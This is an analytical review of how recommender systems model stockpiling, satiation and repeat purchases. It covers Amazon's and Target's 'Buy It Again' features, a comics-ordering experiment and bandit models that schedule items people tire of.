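When the record includes weeks without purchases, a person may have stopped buying because they already have plenty. Suppose a household uses one box of detergent a month. In January the shop cuts the price from £10 to £6, and the household buys three boxes. It buys none in February or March and one in April. This pattern of 3, 0, 0 and 1 looks like a burst of enthusiasm followed by a loss of interest, but the household washed the same amount of clothing every month.

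Hendel and Nevo (2006), in *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior*, modelled stockpiling using two years of purchases by a panel of households. They found that estimates which ignore stockpiling overstate shoppers' responsiveness to a product's own price by 30%. In the detergent example, an analyst who ignored stockpiling would conclude that the household wants three boxes a month at £6 and none at £10. But much of the extra buying during a sale is for later use, so the household buys less in the weeks afterwards.

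The stock follows a simple rule:

stock next month = stock now + purchases − use

The shop sees only the purchases. It could guess the starting stock and assume a constant rate of use, but Kano (2018), in *Consumer Inventory and Demand for Storable Goods*, found that a household's daily use changed with the size of its stock. Kano used a survey that asked households what they had at home as well as what they bought. Suppose a household uses up its third-last box in 20 days, its second-last in 25 and its last in 30. It runs out after 75 days, but a shop that assumes 30 days a box expects the stock to last 90. For the 15 days in between, the shop wrongly treats the household's want as satisfied.

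A full cupboard and satiation both lead to a purchase followed by a gap, so we may not be able to distinguish them from purchase dates alone. We can distinguish them by what changes while the person is away. Someone who goes abroad for a month comes back to the same amount of detergent, because nobody used any. If they had tired of a song before leaving, a month without hearing it would probably have restored some of their enjoyment.

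### An experiment with comics

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by deciding what people get and in what order. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* to test a standard assumption in basic bandit models of repeated choice, that each option's average payoff stays fixed. If the payoff is enjoyment, a person should enjoy the tenth comic from a series as much as the first, allowing for differences between the comics themselves.

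The researchers recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had each read 50 comics in under half an hour. The comics came from five series: *Baldo* (about a family), *The Argyle Sweater* (gags), *The Born Loser* (office life), and the political cartoons of Lisa Benson (conservative) and Nick Anderson (liberal). They chose comics because they are quick to read and few people have strong feelings about them beforehand. They took the 60 comics from each series with the most likes in 2018 and put them in a fixed random order. After each comic, readers rated their enjoyment from 1 to 9 and answered a question to check that they had paid attention.

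The relevant comparison is between two randomly assigned groups. Forty readers cycled through the five series ten times, reading one comic from each series per cycle. Another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, in the same order within each series. If enjoyment didn't depend on what people had just read, the two groups should have given each series about the same average rating.

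The table shows the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks. Positive numbers mean that readers liked a series more when it was mixed with the others. Heavy readers are those who read comics every day.

| Series | All readers | 95% interval, all readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal political | +0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | +1.48 | −0.66 |
| Conservative political | +0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
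| Family | +0.29 | 0.04 to 0.55 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gags | +0.13 | −0.10 to 0.37 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.20 to 0.29 | +0.55 | −0.65 |

All five series scored higher in rotation than in blocks. The differences were statistically significant at the researchers' chosen 10% level for the two political series and the family series, but not for gags and office life. The overall averages were 6.33 in rotation and 6.03 in blocks, a modest gap on a nine-point scale.

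For every series, light readers preferred rotation and heavy readers preferred blocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that light readers may want variety because they are still exploring, or that the two groups satiate at different rates. Under either explanation, a single satiation rate would be wrong for many users.

The groups may also have differed from the start. The same people rated all five series, so if one group happened to include more generous raters, all five differences would shift together. Readers varied a lot in how generously they rated. In the rotation group, the interval for a reader's total score runs from 216 to 417, or about 4.3 to 8.3 points per comic. With this variation, two groups of about 40 would typically differ by around 0.2 points by chance, and the heavy readers numbered only 17 and 16. The intervals in the table probably understate this uncertainty, because the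 researchers resampled ratings at each position separately instead of resampling whole readers.

Nobody can be tired of a series at the first comic, so satiation should produce a gap in ratings between the two orders that starts small and grows during the session. The gap did grow for light readers. For heavy readers it stayed fairly stable, which fits a difference in generosity better than an effect of repetition. The light readers' ratings are therefore the better evidence that repetition lowered enjoyment, and the heavy readers' apparent liking for blocks needs a larger study.

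The order of the comics also changed when people read each series. In blocks, one series filled the first ten places and another the last ten, while in rotation every series was spread over the whole session. A reader who grew bored with the task would give lower ratings to whichever block came last. Boredom that grew steadily can't explain the overall result, because it would help the early blocks about as much as it hurt the late ones, and the average difference would be close to zero instead of 0.30.

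Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people read 50 comics in one sitting, and that comics from the same series can vary in quality. They also had no group that read the comics in a fully random order. The study covers less than half an hour, so it can't show how long the effect lasts or whether enjoyment recovers. The study is reasonable evidence that the order of recommendations can change how much people enjoy them, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is for any particular reader.

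### Data that would identify satiation

Randomised timing controls for differences among people, because chance gives each group a similar mix of tastes. A shop can't make people buy things, but it can randomise who is encouraged to buy. Suppose the pizza app gives half its users, chosen at random, a discount that raises everyone's probability of ordering in week one by 0.2. In week one, 70% of the discount group order, compared with 50% of the rest. In week two, the figures are 43% and 45%. For every 100 people offered it, the discount led to 20 extra orders in week one and 2 fewer in week two, so each extra order reduced the next week's orders by 0.1. This is the true effect, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which users are keen.

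The calculation assumes that the discount affects week two only through the orders in week one. It would be wrong if the discount taught people to wait for the next discount. The app would also need about 9,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. A music service could run a more direct experiment by replaying a song after a random delay and comparing how often people skip it at each delay.

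The same experiment with detergent would also find fewer purchases in week two, but because people had stocked up. Distinguishing stocking up from satiation requires a record of what people have at home, such as Kano's survey. Ownership records matter even more for fulfilled goals, since a shop that knows someone has a working kettle doesn't need to estimate how quickly people tire of kettles. They are much less useful for songs, because owning a recording is weak evidence of whether someone is sick of it.

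The most direct evidence of enjoyment is what people report at the time. A person's ratings can fall from one comic to the next while they keep reading, and a log of comics read would not show the drop. The report has to be prompt because people may not remember their ratings well. After the session, the comics readers in every group could tell whether they had seen a particular comic about 90% of the time, but they were worse at remembering whether they had rated it 5 or higher. Those who had read in rotation were right 69% of the time, and those who had read in blocks only 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

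## How do shops' recommenders decide whether a buyer will buy again?

Shops know when a customer bought something, but they rarely know what the customer has at home or how much they enjoyed the purchase. Some recommenders therefore use the inter-purchase interval, the time between one person's purchases of the same item or kind of item. A short, regular interval suggests a renewable want, such as the want for detergent, while a long interval suggests a durable good, such as a kettle.

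### A penalty for buying recently

Yi, Hsieh and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Demand-Aware Recommendation*, separate how much a person likes an item from whether they currently need anything in its category. The score for an item is

liking − max(0, d − t)

where d is the typical interval for the category and t is the time since the person last bought anything in it. Someone who has never bought from the category gets no penalty. Suppose a customer's liking for a detergent is 2 and the interval for detergents is 30 days. The score is −28 on the day they buy some, −13 after 15 days, and 2 from day 30 onwards.

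The penalty applies to the whole category, including products from other makers. If the shop had given toilet seats their own category with a long repurchase interval, Rayner's purchase would have lowered the score of every toilet seat instead of raising it.

The model of Hu and colleagues can't easily learn this pattern, because it describes each person and each item with only a few dozen numbers. Yi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with made-up data for 50 people and 100 durable goods. They built the preferences from 10 factors, so 10 numbers for each person and each item are enough to reproduce them. After they subtracted the penalties, reproducing the scores took 50 numbers for each, the most that a table of that size can require.

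Training has to find both the likings and the intervals from a record of purchases. It does this by minimising

η Σ max(0, 1 − score)² + (1 − η) Σ liking² + λ × complexity

The first sum covers purchases and adds a loss whenever the score at the time of purchase was below 1. The second covers everything people didn't buy and pulls those likings towards zero. The constant η sets the balance between the two, because not buying something is weak evidence of not wanting it. The last term keeps the number of underlying factors small. Since a score of 1 is enough to avoid a loss on a purchase, most likings are probably small numbers. A penalty counted in days will outweigh them until the interval is nearly over, so its effect will end fairly abruptly instead of fading gradually.

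The algorithm alternates between adjusting the likings with the intervals fixed and adjusting the intervals with the likings fixed. If someone with a liking of 1 for a detergent buys it 20 days after their last purchase, any interval up to 20 days gives a score of 1 and no loss. An interval of 25 days gives a score of −4 and a loss of 25 before weighting, so quick repeat purchases lower the estimated interval.

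Nothing in the loss pushes the estimated interval up, because the second sum uses the liking without the penalty. A household that waits a year between purchases adds no loss to a model with an interval of one week. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates tend to fall near the shortest gap between purchases in each category. Because the model uses the same interval for everyone, a few people who buy two televisions in quick succession can make it much too short for other buyers.

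Some of the estimated intervals between purchases, from a sample of 300 Amazon reviewers, are sensible, such as 326 days for car products, 271 for garden products and 0 for groceries. But the estimate is 158 days for digital music and 38 for musical instruments, and if instruments are the durable good, their interval should be the longer one. The categories are broad, so "musical instruments" may include guitar strings. The estimates also rely on review dates, and people may write reviews long after buying.

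On this sample and another of 377 shoppers from the Chinese site Tmall, the method beat six others at predicting which category a person would buy from. Yi and colleagues then ran it on more than 72 million Amazon reviews by 19.8 million people. On average, the item a person reviewed appeared 16.7% of the way down the method's ranking, compared with 27.3% for Hu and colleagues' method and 38.4% for an older method that treats purchase counts as ratings.

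It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the intervals. Some of them were far shorter on the full data than in the sample, yet the method still easily outperformed the others, and Yi and colleagues did not test the same method without intervals. They also picked the test records at random from each person's history, so the training data could include purchases made after the ones being predicted, which a real shop would not have.

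### Whether a product repeats, and when

Amazon's "Buy It Again" feature recommends only products the customer has already bought. Bhagat, Muralidharan and colleagues (2018), in *Buy It Again*, explain that most recommendations at Amazon and elsewhere use past purchases to suggest similar products. In January 2014, they looked at popular shopping sites and found no feature that prompted customers to buy the same product again. For each past purchase, their method estimates the chance that the customer will ever buy the product again and multiplies it by an estimate of how likely a repeat purchase, if there is one, is to come at this time.

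The first estimate of whether customers will buy a product again is the share of its buyers who have bought it more than once. Products below a threshold are never recommended for repurchase. Most kettles would probably fall below it, although Bhagat and colleagues found repeat buying in some electronics, including HDMI cables and memory cards. Excluding kettles avoids recommending another one to someone whose kettle still works, but it also prevents the recommender from suggesting a replacement when that kettle breaks.

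For the timing, the simplest version uses the gaps between purchases among all the product's repeat customers. A more personal version estimates how often this particular customer buys it:

rate = (k + α) / (T + β)

Here k is the number of times the customer has bought the product and T is the time since the first purchase. The constants α and β come from other customers' behaviour and steady the estimate when a customer has bought only a few times. This formula has the same flaw as a simple count. The estimated rate is higher just after a purchase than just before it, because the purchase adds 1 to k while T barely changes.

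Bhagat and colleagues corrected this by replacing T with the time from the first purchase to the last, plus twice the difference between the time since the last purchase and the customer's usual gap. The rate now peaks when the usual gap has passed. Their example is a customer who buys paper towels and detergent:

| | Paper towels | Detergent |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy the product again | 22% | 21% |
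| This customer's purchases in the past year | 4 | 3 |
| Most customers' gap | 2 months | 3 months |
| This customer's last purchase | 1 week ago | 3 months ago |
| Rate before the correction | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Rate after the correction | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Before the correction, the feature would put the towels first, a week after the customer bought some. Afterwards, it puts the detergent first.

Amazon tested the feature on its personalised recommendations page in two randomised experiments of 14 days each. Adding the feature with the simplest timing model raised the page's product click rate by 7.1%, even though it often displaced another set of recommendations. Switching to the corrected personal model raised clicks by a further 1.3%. This is good evidence that reminders can be useful when the shop chooses products that people rebuy and considers timing.

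However, the model treats purchases of different products as independent. If a household buys another brand of detergent because its usual one is out of stock, the model still times the next reminder from the last purchase of the usual brand, so the reminder arrives when the household already has plenty of detergent.

### Predicting the category before the item

Target, an American retailer, first predicts which categories a shopper will buy from again, then which items. According to *Personalized Category Frequency prediction for Buy It Again recommendations*, most items in Target's records had few repeat purchases over 18 months, while most categories had many. Shoppers often try a different brand or flavour, so they can buy from a category regularly even if they don't buy any one product regularly.

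A small neural network predicts which categories each customer will buy from next. Its inputs include how many times the customer has bought from a category, how long ago they last did, and how soon other customers usually return to it. For example, people mostly rebuy bananas after 7 days and cleaning supplies after 21. Another input is a forecast of when the customer will run out, based on how fast they seem to use the product, such as two ounces of shampoo a day. The forecast is rough, since the network has no data on how much the customer has left at home. It was among the most influential inputs and mattered more than other customers' return times.

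Within each category, a simpler rule ranks items by how often and how recently the customer bought them. This second step caused the yogurt complaints described in the first section, which came from staff who tried the feature before launch. The system correctly predicted that they would buy yogurt again but picked the wrong yogurt. The developers added the two-purchase rule described in that section and also removed items that customers in general rarely rebuy.

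In a live test, Target compared the new system with a list of each customer's most frequently bought items. Clicks rose by 6%, the share of clicks that led to a purchase the same day rose by 8.5%, and units sold rose by 27.5%. In *Elevating Guest Repurchasing Behavior Using Buy It Again Recommendations* (Chennu, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Target's engineers still say such recommendations play a key role.

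### Suggesting what goes with the purchase

A kettle buyer may have no use for another kettle but still want a descaler. *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (Osowska-Kurczab, Nazarko and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of finding such complements at Allegro, an online marketplace. When a customer puts a professional camera in their cart, the shop could suggest a matching lens, a tripod or another camera body. People buy things together for many reasons, so records of joint purchases alone often don't show which products work together. Allegro therefore also restricts suggestions to a prepared list of complementary categories.

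A phone case complements a phone, but an Android case won't fit an iPhone, so a recommender can choose the right category and still suggest the wrong product. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track*, human assessors judged how products were related, because clicks and purchases don't show this directly. All five submitted sets of recommendations were worse at finding complements than substitutes. Only one team took part, so this is limited evidence that complements are harder to find in general.

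Some recent systems use language models to work out what role a purchase plays. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Users*, built one for the shopping service of Kuaishou, a Chinese platform. The system describes each item by its popularity, its price level, whether it is durable or fast-moving, and how it relates to the user's interests. The language model infers what role the next item should play, then chooses an item. To find less obvious suggestions, the system also swaps in other possible roles and has the model choose an item for each. The prompt's example is someone who has bought a games console and now wants a controller.

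In a live test on 10% of traffic over several weeks, orders from the targeted users rose by 6.71% according to the detailed results, or 7.3% according to the abstract. These users had bought nothing for 30 days, so the test gives little evidence about what to show someone the day after they buy a console. It also compared the whole system with Kuaishou's existing one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about roles.

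Two details of the design could cause the errors this kind of reasoning should prevent. The system classifies an item as durable or fast-moving by its category's total sales, so a category in which huge numbers of people each buy one item could count as fast-moving. The prompt also forbids suggesting any item in the user's history, which rules out the detergent they always buy but allows a different model of the kettle they bought yesterday.

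Taobao, another Chinese shopping service, tested a small language model that ran on customers' phones and predicted their next search, so that the app could recommend matching products (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *RecGPT-Mobile*). Over a month, clicks rose by 1.3% and payments by 2.3% on the page customers see after paying. This suggests that people who have just bought something are often willing to buy something else. The results don't show how many of the extra purchases were accessories, refills or more of the same.

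*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same company, measured when reasoning helps predict a user's next search. It scored the match between predicted and actual searches by word overlap, from 0 to 1. Written reasoning raised the score by 0.085 when the search was related to an earlier purchase, but by only 0.023 when recent behaviour pointed directly to the search. However, the researchers supplied the reasoning instead of having the model produce it, and their prompt for writing it includes the correct search. Their instructions also count "alternative styles within a category" as relevant after a purchase, so they don't rule out suggesting another kettle to someone who has bought one.

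### Is it worth advertising to people who have just bought?

It can be reasonable for a shop to show kettles to people who have just bought one. Some will return the kettle and need a replacement, and others will want a second one as a gift or for the office. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recent buyers will buy another kettle within a month, compared with 5 of every 1,000 customers chosen at random. Recent buyers are then four times as likely to buy a kettle, even though 980 of every 1,000 won't. As with the pizza app in the last section, buyers can be less interested than they were before their purchase and still be more interested than the average customer.

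But an advert is only worth its cost if it leads to sales that would not have happened without it. Someone returning a faulty kettle, for example, already knows they need another. Suppose that 18 of the 20 recent buyers who bought after seeing the advert would have bought anyway, compared with 2 of the 5 strangers who did. The advert then adds two sales among the recent buyers and three among the strangers, so the strangers are the better group to target even though they buy at a lower rate.

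The average stranger is also a weak comparison, because the shop could show the kettle to someone who looked at several this week and hasn't bought one, or show the recent buyer a descaler. The shop can also often identify recent buyers who may want another kettle. A customer returning a kettle usually has to tell the shop, and one sending a gift may ask for gift wrapping or give another address. The shop could wait for such a sign instead of advertising kettles to every recent buyer.

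Some evidence supports parts of the defence. People do buy extra HDMI cables, and the repeat purchases of *Frozen* in the first section may have been gifts. The Amazon and Taobao tests also show that recent customers can be a good audience. But Amazon chose products with a record of repeat buying, and Taobao predicted each customer's next search. Neither test establishes whether the repeated advert pays, because neither randomly assigned recent buyers of a durable good to see or not see another of the same kind and then compared sales between the two groups.

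A direct test would need a large shop. If 1% of recent buyers would buy another kettle anyway, and the advert raised this to 1.1%, the shop would need about 163,000 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test should also count returns and cancelled email subscriptions, because sales alone would not capture the annoyance Rayner described.

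### How scoring can reward false continuation

Before a live test, developers usually compare recommenders on past data. They hide some of what people clicked or bought and check how highly each system ranks it. Suppose 3 of 100 recent kettle buyers next buy another kettle. The other 97 buy a wide range of things, most often a descaler, which 2 of them buy. If each system can make one suggestion, a system that shows everyone another kettle scores 3% and one that shows everyone a descaler scores 2%. The kettle system scores higher even though it wrongly suggests a second kettle to 97 people, because the score treats an unwanted second kettle and an unwanted descaler as equal mistakes.

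Predicting clicks can make this worse. Someone who has just bought a kettle may click on another to check whether they paid too much, and the score counts that click as a success. People can also only click on what the shop shows them, so past behaviour reflects earlier exposure, as Chen and colleagues point out. If the old system showed kettles to kettle buyers, some of them will have clicked, and a new system scores well for predicting those clicks. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another system at Taobao, argues more broadly that models trained to predict the next interaction amplify interests a user has already revealed.

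Amazon's results show that a recommender can score well even when its timing is bad. Bhagat and colleagues tested their models on one week of purchases and measured the share of the top three suggestions that customers bought. The simplest timing model improved this share by 8% over a model that ignored timing, and the uncorrected personal model improved it by 32%. But they never tested the uncorrected model on the public site, because internal testers complained that it recommended products too early. It may have scored well because its correct suggestions of products that households buy almost every week outweighed its premature reminders about paper towels.

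The corrected model improved the share by 37%, so the offline test correctly ranked the best of the four models first. But the test showed only a small gap between a model with an obvious timing error and one without it. It also ranked the uncorrected model far above the simplest timing model, which raised clicks by 7.1% in the live test.

Target's results also differ between offline and live tests. On public grocery data from Instacart, the top ten items on a list of each customer's most frequent purchases covered 34% of their next basket, compared with 25% for Target's category system. The simple list also covered more of the next basket on another of the four public datasets. On Target's site, the category system did better on all three live measures. The customers and products were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a shop relying on the Instacart score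 would have chosen the simple list.

Removing past purchases from the test, as Hu and colleagues did with programmes people had already watched, doesn't solve the problem, because a system then gets no credit for suggesting a customer's usual detergent but can still get credit for suggesting a different kettle to someone who already bought one. A more useful test would keep repeat purchases and report results by category and by time since the last purchase. This would separate a timely reminder to buy detergent from one that arrives a week after the customer bought some.

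Live tests avoid some of these problems because they measure how people respond to the new suggestions. Clicks and sales still don't distinguish a customer who ignores a suggestion from one who finds it irritating. At both Amazon and Target, the developers learned about the unwanted reminders from coworkers who used the feature and complained.

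## How should a recommender space out things people tire of?

A shop can use past purchases to time its reminders to buy more detergent. Songs don't get used up, so the best time to suggest one again depends on how quickly the listener tires of it and how quickly their interest recovers. A music service usually has to infer both from what people play.

*Just in Time Recommendations* (Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues, 2015) models listeners as moving between two states for each song they know. In the engaged state, called sensitization, they replay the song after short gaps, and in the bored state they replay it after long ones. Kapoor's doctoral thesis, *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention* (2014), describes the method and results. The model uses the gaps so far to estimate which state the listener is in and how likely they are to play the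 song now. In the engaged state, this chance is highest just after the last play and then falls. In the bored state, it rises for a while before it falls. A song's score can therefore rise while the listener leaves it alone, which can't happen in a model that just gives more weight to recent plays.

Kapoor fitted the model to three months of listening by 687 users of the music service Last.fm, then used it to rank songs they already knew for each session in the fourth month. On average, its top ten included 21.5% of the familiar songs that a listener played in a session, compared with 18.4% for a model that weighted recent plays more heavily. The two models were almost equal on songs in the engaged state (47.9% and 47.5%), but the new model did better on songs in the bored state (10.9% and 6.3%). Songs in the bored state made up about 77% of repeat listening, so a service that suggests only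 what someone has played lately misses most of the songs they will return to.

The model infers boredom only from long gaps between plays of a song, and nobody asked the listeners whether they were bored. A long gap may also mean that the listener forgot the song or plays it only at Christmas. This ambiguity matters little for ranking songs, but it makes the results weak evidence that satiation caused the gaps.

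People can also tire of a suggestion they never accept. On Microsoft's Bing news service, clicks on a story fell sharply when the service kept showing it to the same person. Accounting for how each reader had responded to earlier showings improved the ranking by up to 15% for all users and 34% for heavy users. The improved ranking sometimes moved a story up after a reader had seen it, so a fixed penalty for repetition would have been wrong.

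But a falling click rate doesn't prove that readers are tired of a story. Suppose 20 of 100 readers are interested in it, and each has a 50% chance of clicking whenever they see it. About ten click the first time. The other ten interested readers see it again and about five click, so the click rate halves even though nobody has tired of it. Those who clicked have read the story, which fulfills the goal for most of them.

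### A reward that falls and rebounds

Kapoor's model predicts when someone will return to a song, but it wasn't built to work out what a different schedule would do. Researchers usually study schedules with bandits, models of repeated choice whose basic versions assume that an option's average payoff never changes. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let it fall with use and recover with rest:

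reward = b − λs

Here b is the item's base reward, s is the person's satiation with it, and λ is how much satiation reduces the reward. Satiation follows the recursion of Baucells and Sarin, with a retention factor γ, plus random noise.

With a base reward of 3, λ = 3, γ = 0.5 and no noise, playing a song four times in a row gives rewards of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. If the listener then hears other music for three rounds, the next play of the song gives a reward of 2.65.

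The reward can also fall below zero. If λ is 4 instead of 3, the same four plays give rewards of 3, 1, 0 and −0.5. Leqi and colleagues point out that one option can be to recommend nothing, with a reward of 0. A negative reward then means that the person would rather have no recommendation, which the scores of a reward model trained only on comparisons can't show.

The model tracks satiation with each item separately, so tiring of one restaurant's pizza doesn't lower the reward for another's. Someone who is sick of the first is probably less keen on the second too, as McAlister's attribute model would predict. Leqi and colleagues leave such links between items for future work.

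### When the best choice now is a mistake

The simplest way to schedule items is to pick whichever one gives the highest reward at the moment, which is called a greedy policy. Leqi and colleagues prove that this is optimal when all the items are alike and satiation has no random component. Every schedule then collects the same base rewards, so only the spacing matters. With λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, playing a song again after one round lowers its reward by 1.5, while playing it again after three rounds lowers it by only 0.375. The greedy policy always picks the song that has gone unplayed the longest, so it rotates through them all. With three such songs, rotating for six rounds gives a total reward of 16.88, compared with 13.50 for playing each song twice in a row. The system doesn't need to know λ or γ to do this.

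Rotation also fits the overall result of the comics experiment, but a recommender can overdo it by constantly adding unfamiliar items. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that people can tolerate only so much novelty, and that the limit differs between users.

When items differ, the greedy policy can fail because it uses up a good item too soon. Leqi and colleagues give a two-item example. In a three-round version of it, item A has a base reward of 1 and item B has 1.75, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 for both.

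| Round | Greedy choice | Reward | Choice with a wait | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1.75 | B | 1.75 |
| 2 | B | 1.25 | A | 1.00 |
| 3 | B | 1.00 | B | 1.50 |
| Total | | 4.00 | | 4.25 |

In round two, B still has a higher reward than A, so the greedy policy plays B again. Playing A instead lowers that round's reward by 0.25 but lets B recover, which raises the reward in round three by 0.50. The net gain is 0.25.

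Finding the best schedule takes much more computation than picking the item with the highest immediate reward each round. Five items can fill 30 rounds in about 9 × 10²⁰ different ways. In a simulation of this size, Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find the best schedule with optimisation software. Planning up to 15 rounds at a time took under two seconds and earned a similar total reward.

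### Learning how quickly someone tires

The calculations above assume that the system knows b, λ and γ. When it doesn't, Leqi and colleagues use an algorithm they call explore-estimate-plan. It first plays each item many times in a row. The first play gives the base reward, since the person has no satiation with the item yet, and each later play shows how far the reward has dropped. In the example with rewards of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, the drops from the base are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and they follow a straight-line rule:

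next drop = 0.5 × current drop + 1.5

The slope is γ, which is 0.5. The constant, 1.5, is λ times γ, so λ = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. With noisy data, the algorithm fits the line by least squares. It then plans a few rounds at a time as if its estimates were correct.

Leqi and colleagues prove a limit on the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a planner that knows the true values. Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T. Ignoring the logarithm, running for eight times as long multiplies this limit by four, so the limit on the average loss per round halves. The algorithm's average reward therefore gets close to the informed planner's in the long run, but the result doesn't establish how many rounds a real service would need.

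The comparison also favours the algorithm. It restarts every few rounds from the user's current state, so if exploration has left a listener sick of every song, the informed planner has to start with that same listener. With five songs and 1,000 rounds, the algorithm would spend about 100 rounds exploring and play each song about 20 times in a row. The listeners in Redden's chorus example had apparently recovered little three weeks after that many plays. Leqi and colleagues also analyse a version that cycles through the items while exploring, which a real service would probably have to use.

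The tests used five simulated items over 60 to 400 rounds, and regret grew at close to the predicted rate. The simulated users followed the model exactly, and the algorithm received a numerical reward after every play, whereas a music service usually gets only a record of whether someone skipped the song.

### Counting only the time since the last use

Some models make the reward depend only on how long ago the person last had the item. In recharging bandits, which Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica introduced in 2018, the reward rises with this time. If the rise also slows as the gap grows, even spacing is best. For example, if the reward is the square root of the number of rounds since the item's last use, two uses after gaps of two rounds each give a total of 2.83, while gaps of one and three rounds give 2.73.

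In *Recovering Bandits*, Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019) allow the reward to rise or fall with time. In their example, a shopping site's bandit has learned that a television is a good suggestion. After someone buys one, the value of suggesting it drops immediately, then may rise again as the television nears the end of its life. The value of suggesting a series can instead fall over time, because viewers who haven't watched for a while may lose interest.

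Such varied curves are harder to learn. With ten items and 30 possible delays, a system that treated every combination separately would have to estimate 300 payoffs. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here assumes similar delays have similar payoffs, so a reward observed after six days helps estimate the payoff after seven. The method also gives the uncertainty of its estimate at each delay, which the system uses to decide what to try next.

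Like the rebounding model, this model plans several steps ahead. Suppose two items each give a reward of 1 now. After a round without being recommended, the first would give 2, while the second would still give 1. Recommending the second item and then the first gives a total reward of 3 over two rounds, while the opposite order gives 2.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. *NeurWIN* (2021) avoids searching them by training a neural network to score each item based on that item's own state. The system then picks the item with the highest score. In simulations, this did better than a simplified search over the next 20 steps.

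A model that only records the time since the last play has to make the same prediction for a song played once as for one played four times in a row. With the earlier numbers for the rebounding model, the song's reward immediately afterward is 1.5 after a single play and 0.19 after four in a row.

*Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoids this by basing the reward on how often something appeared in a window of recent recommendations. But with ten genres and a window of only five, the system may have to consider 100,000 possible histories when it plans.

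### Learned boredom thresholds

*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) uses a simpler rule with a separate threshold for each person and activity. Zvi and Kaminka designed it for ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities such as music, drawing and health check-ins to older people. The robot can keep making suggestions until the user rejects one, which ends the session.

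The rule assumes the user always rejects an activity if the robot suggested it too recently, and otherwise accepts it with a fixed probability. The algorithm finds how long the gap between suggestions must be by a kind of binary search, keeping a lower and an upper limit on that length and trying the activity after different gaps. In the faster version, once it has tried a gap at least five times, it raises the lower limit if the user has accepted fewer than 5% of those suggestions, and otherwise reduces the upper one. Once the limits are close together, an ordinary bandit learns how much the user likes the activity when they aren't bored.

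Zvi and Kaminka tested this on simulated users based on 117 real ElliQ profiles and 42 activities. In one version, boredom depended on the gap since the last suggestion. In the other, which they call capping, it depended on how many recent sessions had included the activity. The table compares an ordinary bandit with the same bandit after it had learned the thresholds.

| Source of boredom | Accepted activities per session, ordinary bandit | With learned thresholds | Average sessions spent learning |
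|---|---|---|---|
| Short gaps | 2.49 | 4.58 | 562 |
| Too many recent suggestions | 5.22 | 7.08 | 1,009 |

The improvement is large, but only the users' preferences came from the profiles. Zvi and Kaminka drew most of the boredom thresholds at random and gave the simulated users the kind of sharp threshold the algorithm is designed to find. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can find such thresholds if people have them. Real users may tire gradually, or their thresholds may change while the robot is still learning.

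Learning is also slow. At two sessions a day, 562 sessions take about nine months. For one simulated user, the average fell from 519 sessions to 299 when the system started with a rough estimate of each threshold and tested well-liked activities first. Those estimates came from the true thresholds, though, and a real service would have to derive them from other users.

A separate trial with 34 people used the real robot. A bandit raised the share of suggestions they accepted from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, while the company's existing rules achieved 64.7%. The trial is evidence that learning people's preferences helps, but it didn't test whether the robot can learn when they get bored, because both methods used spacing limits set by the company.

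### When exposure increases liking

Spacing helps if repetition lowers enjoyment, but it can be a mistake if people need repetition to start liking something. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated three psychological effects that lead to different predictions.

The first is mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. In the simulation, each showing moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards the item. If the fraction is 0.1 and sports items have a value of 1, a user's liking for sport rises from 0 to 0.10 after one showing, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each extra look at a product's shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points out of 7. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03.

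In hedonic adaptation, people's feelings drift back to a baseline whatever the system shows them. In one cited study, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

Curmei and colleagues base the third effect on operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has rewarded them. In their model, liking rises when an item is better than the user has come to expect and falls when it is worse. If a greedy recommender keeps showing a favourite item, liking grows until expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then starts a decline that continues until the user loses interest. In a log, this decline would look much like satiation, but in the model it comes from expectations, so a rest might help only if expectations fell during it. The researchers found no evidence of such cycles in the psychology they reviewed, and they present the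 models as ideas to test against real data.

Curmei and colleagues also built a recommender that takes advantage of mere exposure by suggesting only items in the direction a user's preferences have just moved. In the simulation, it produced higher ratings and more varied viewing than a standard method that is optimal when tastes are fixed. It did so by changing users' tastes, which the researchers consider arguably undesirable. A company that measured only ratings and variety would have concluded that users were better off.

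### Does better timing benefit the user?

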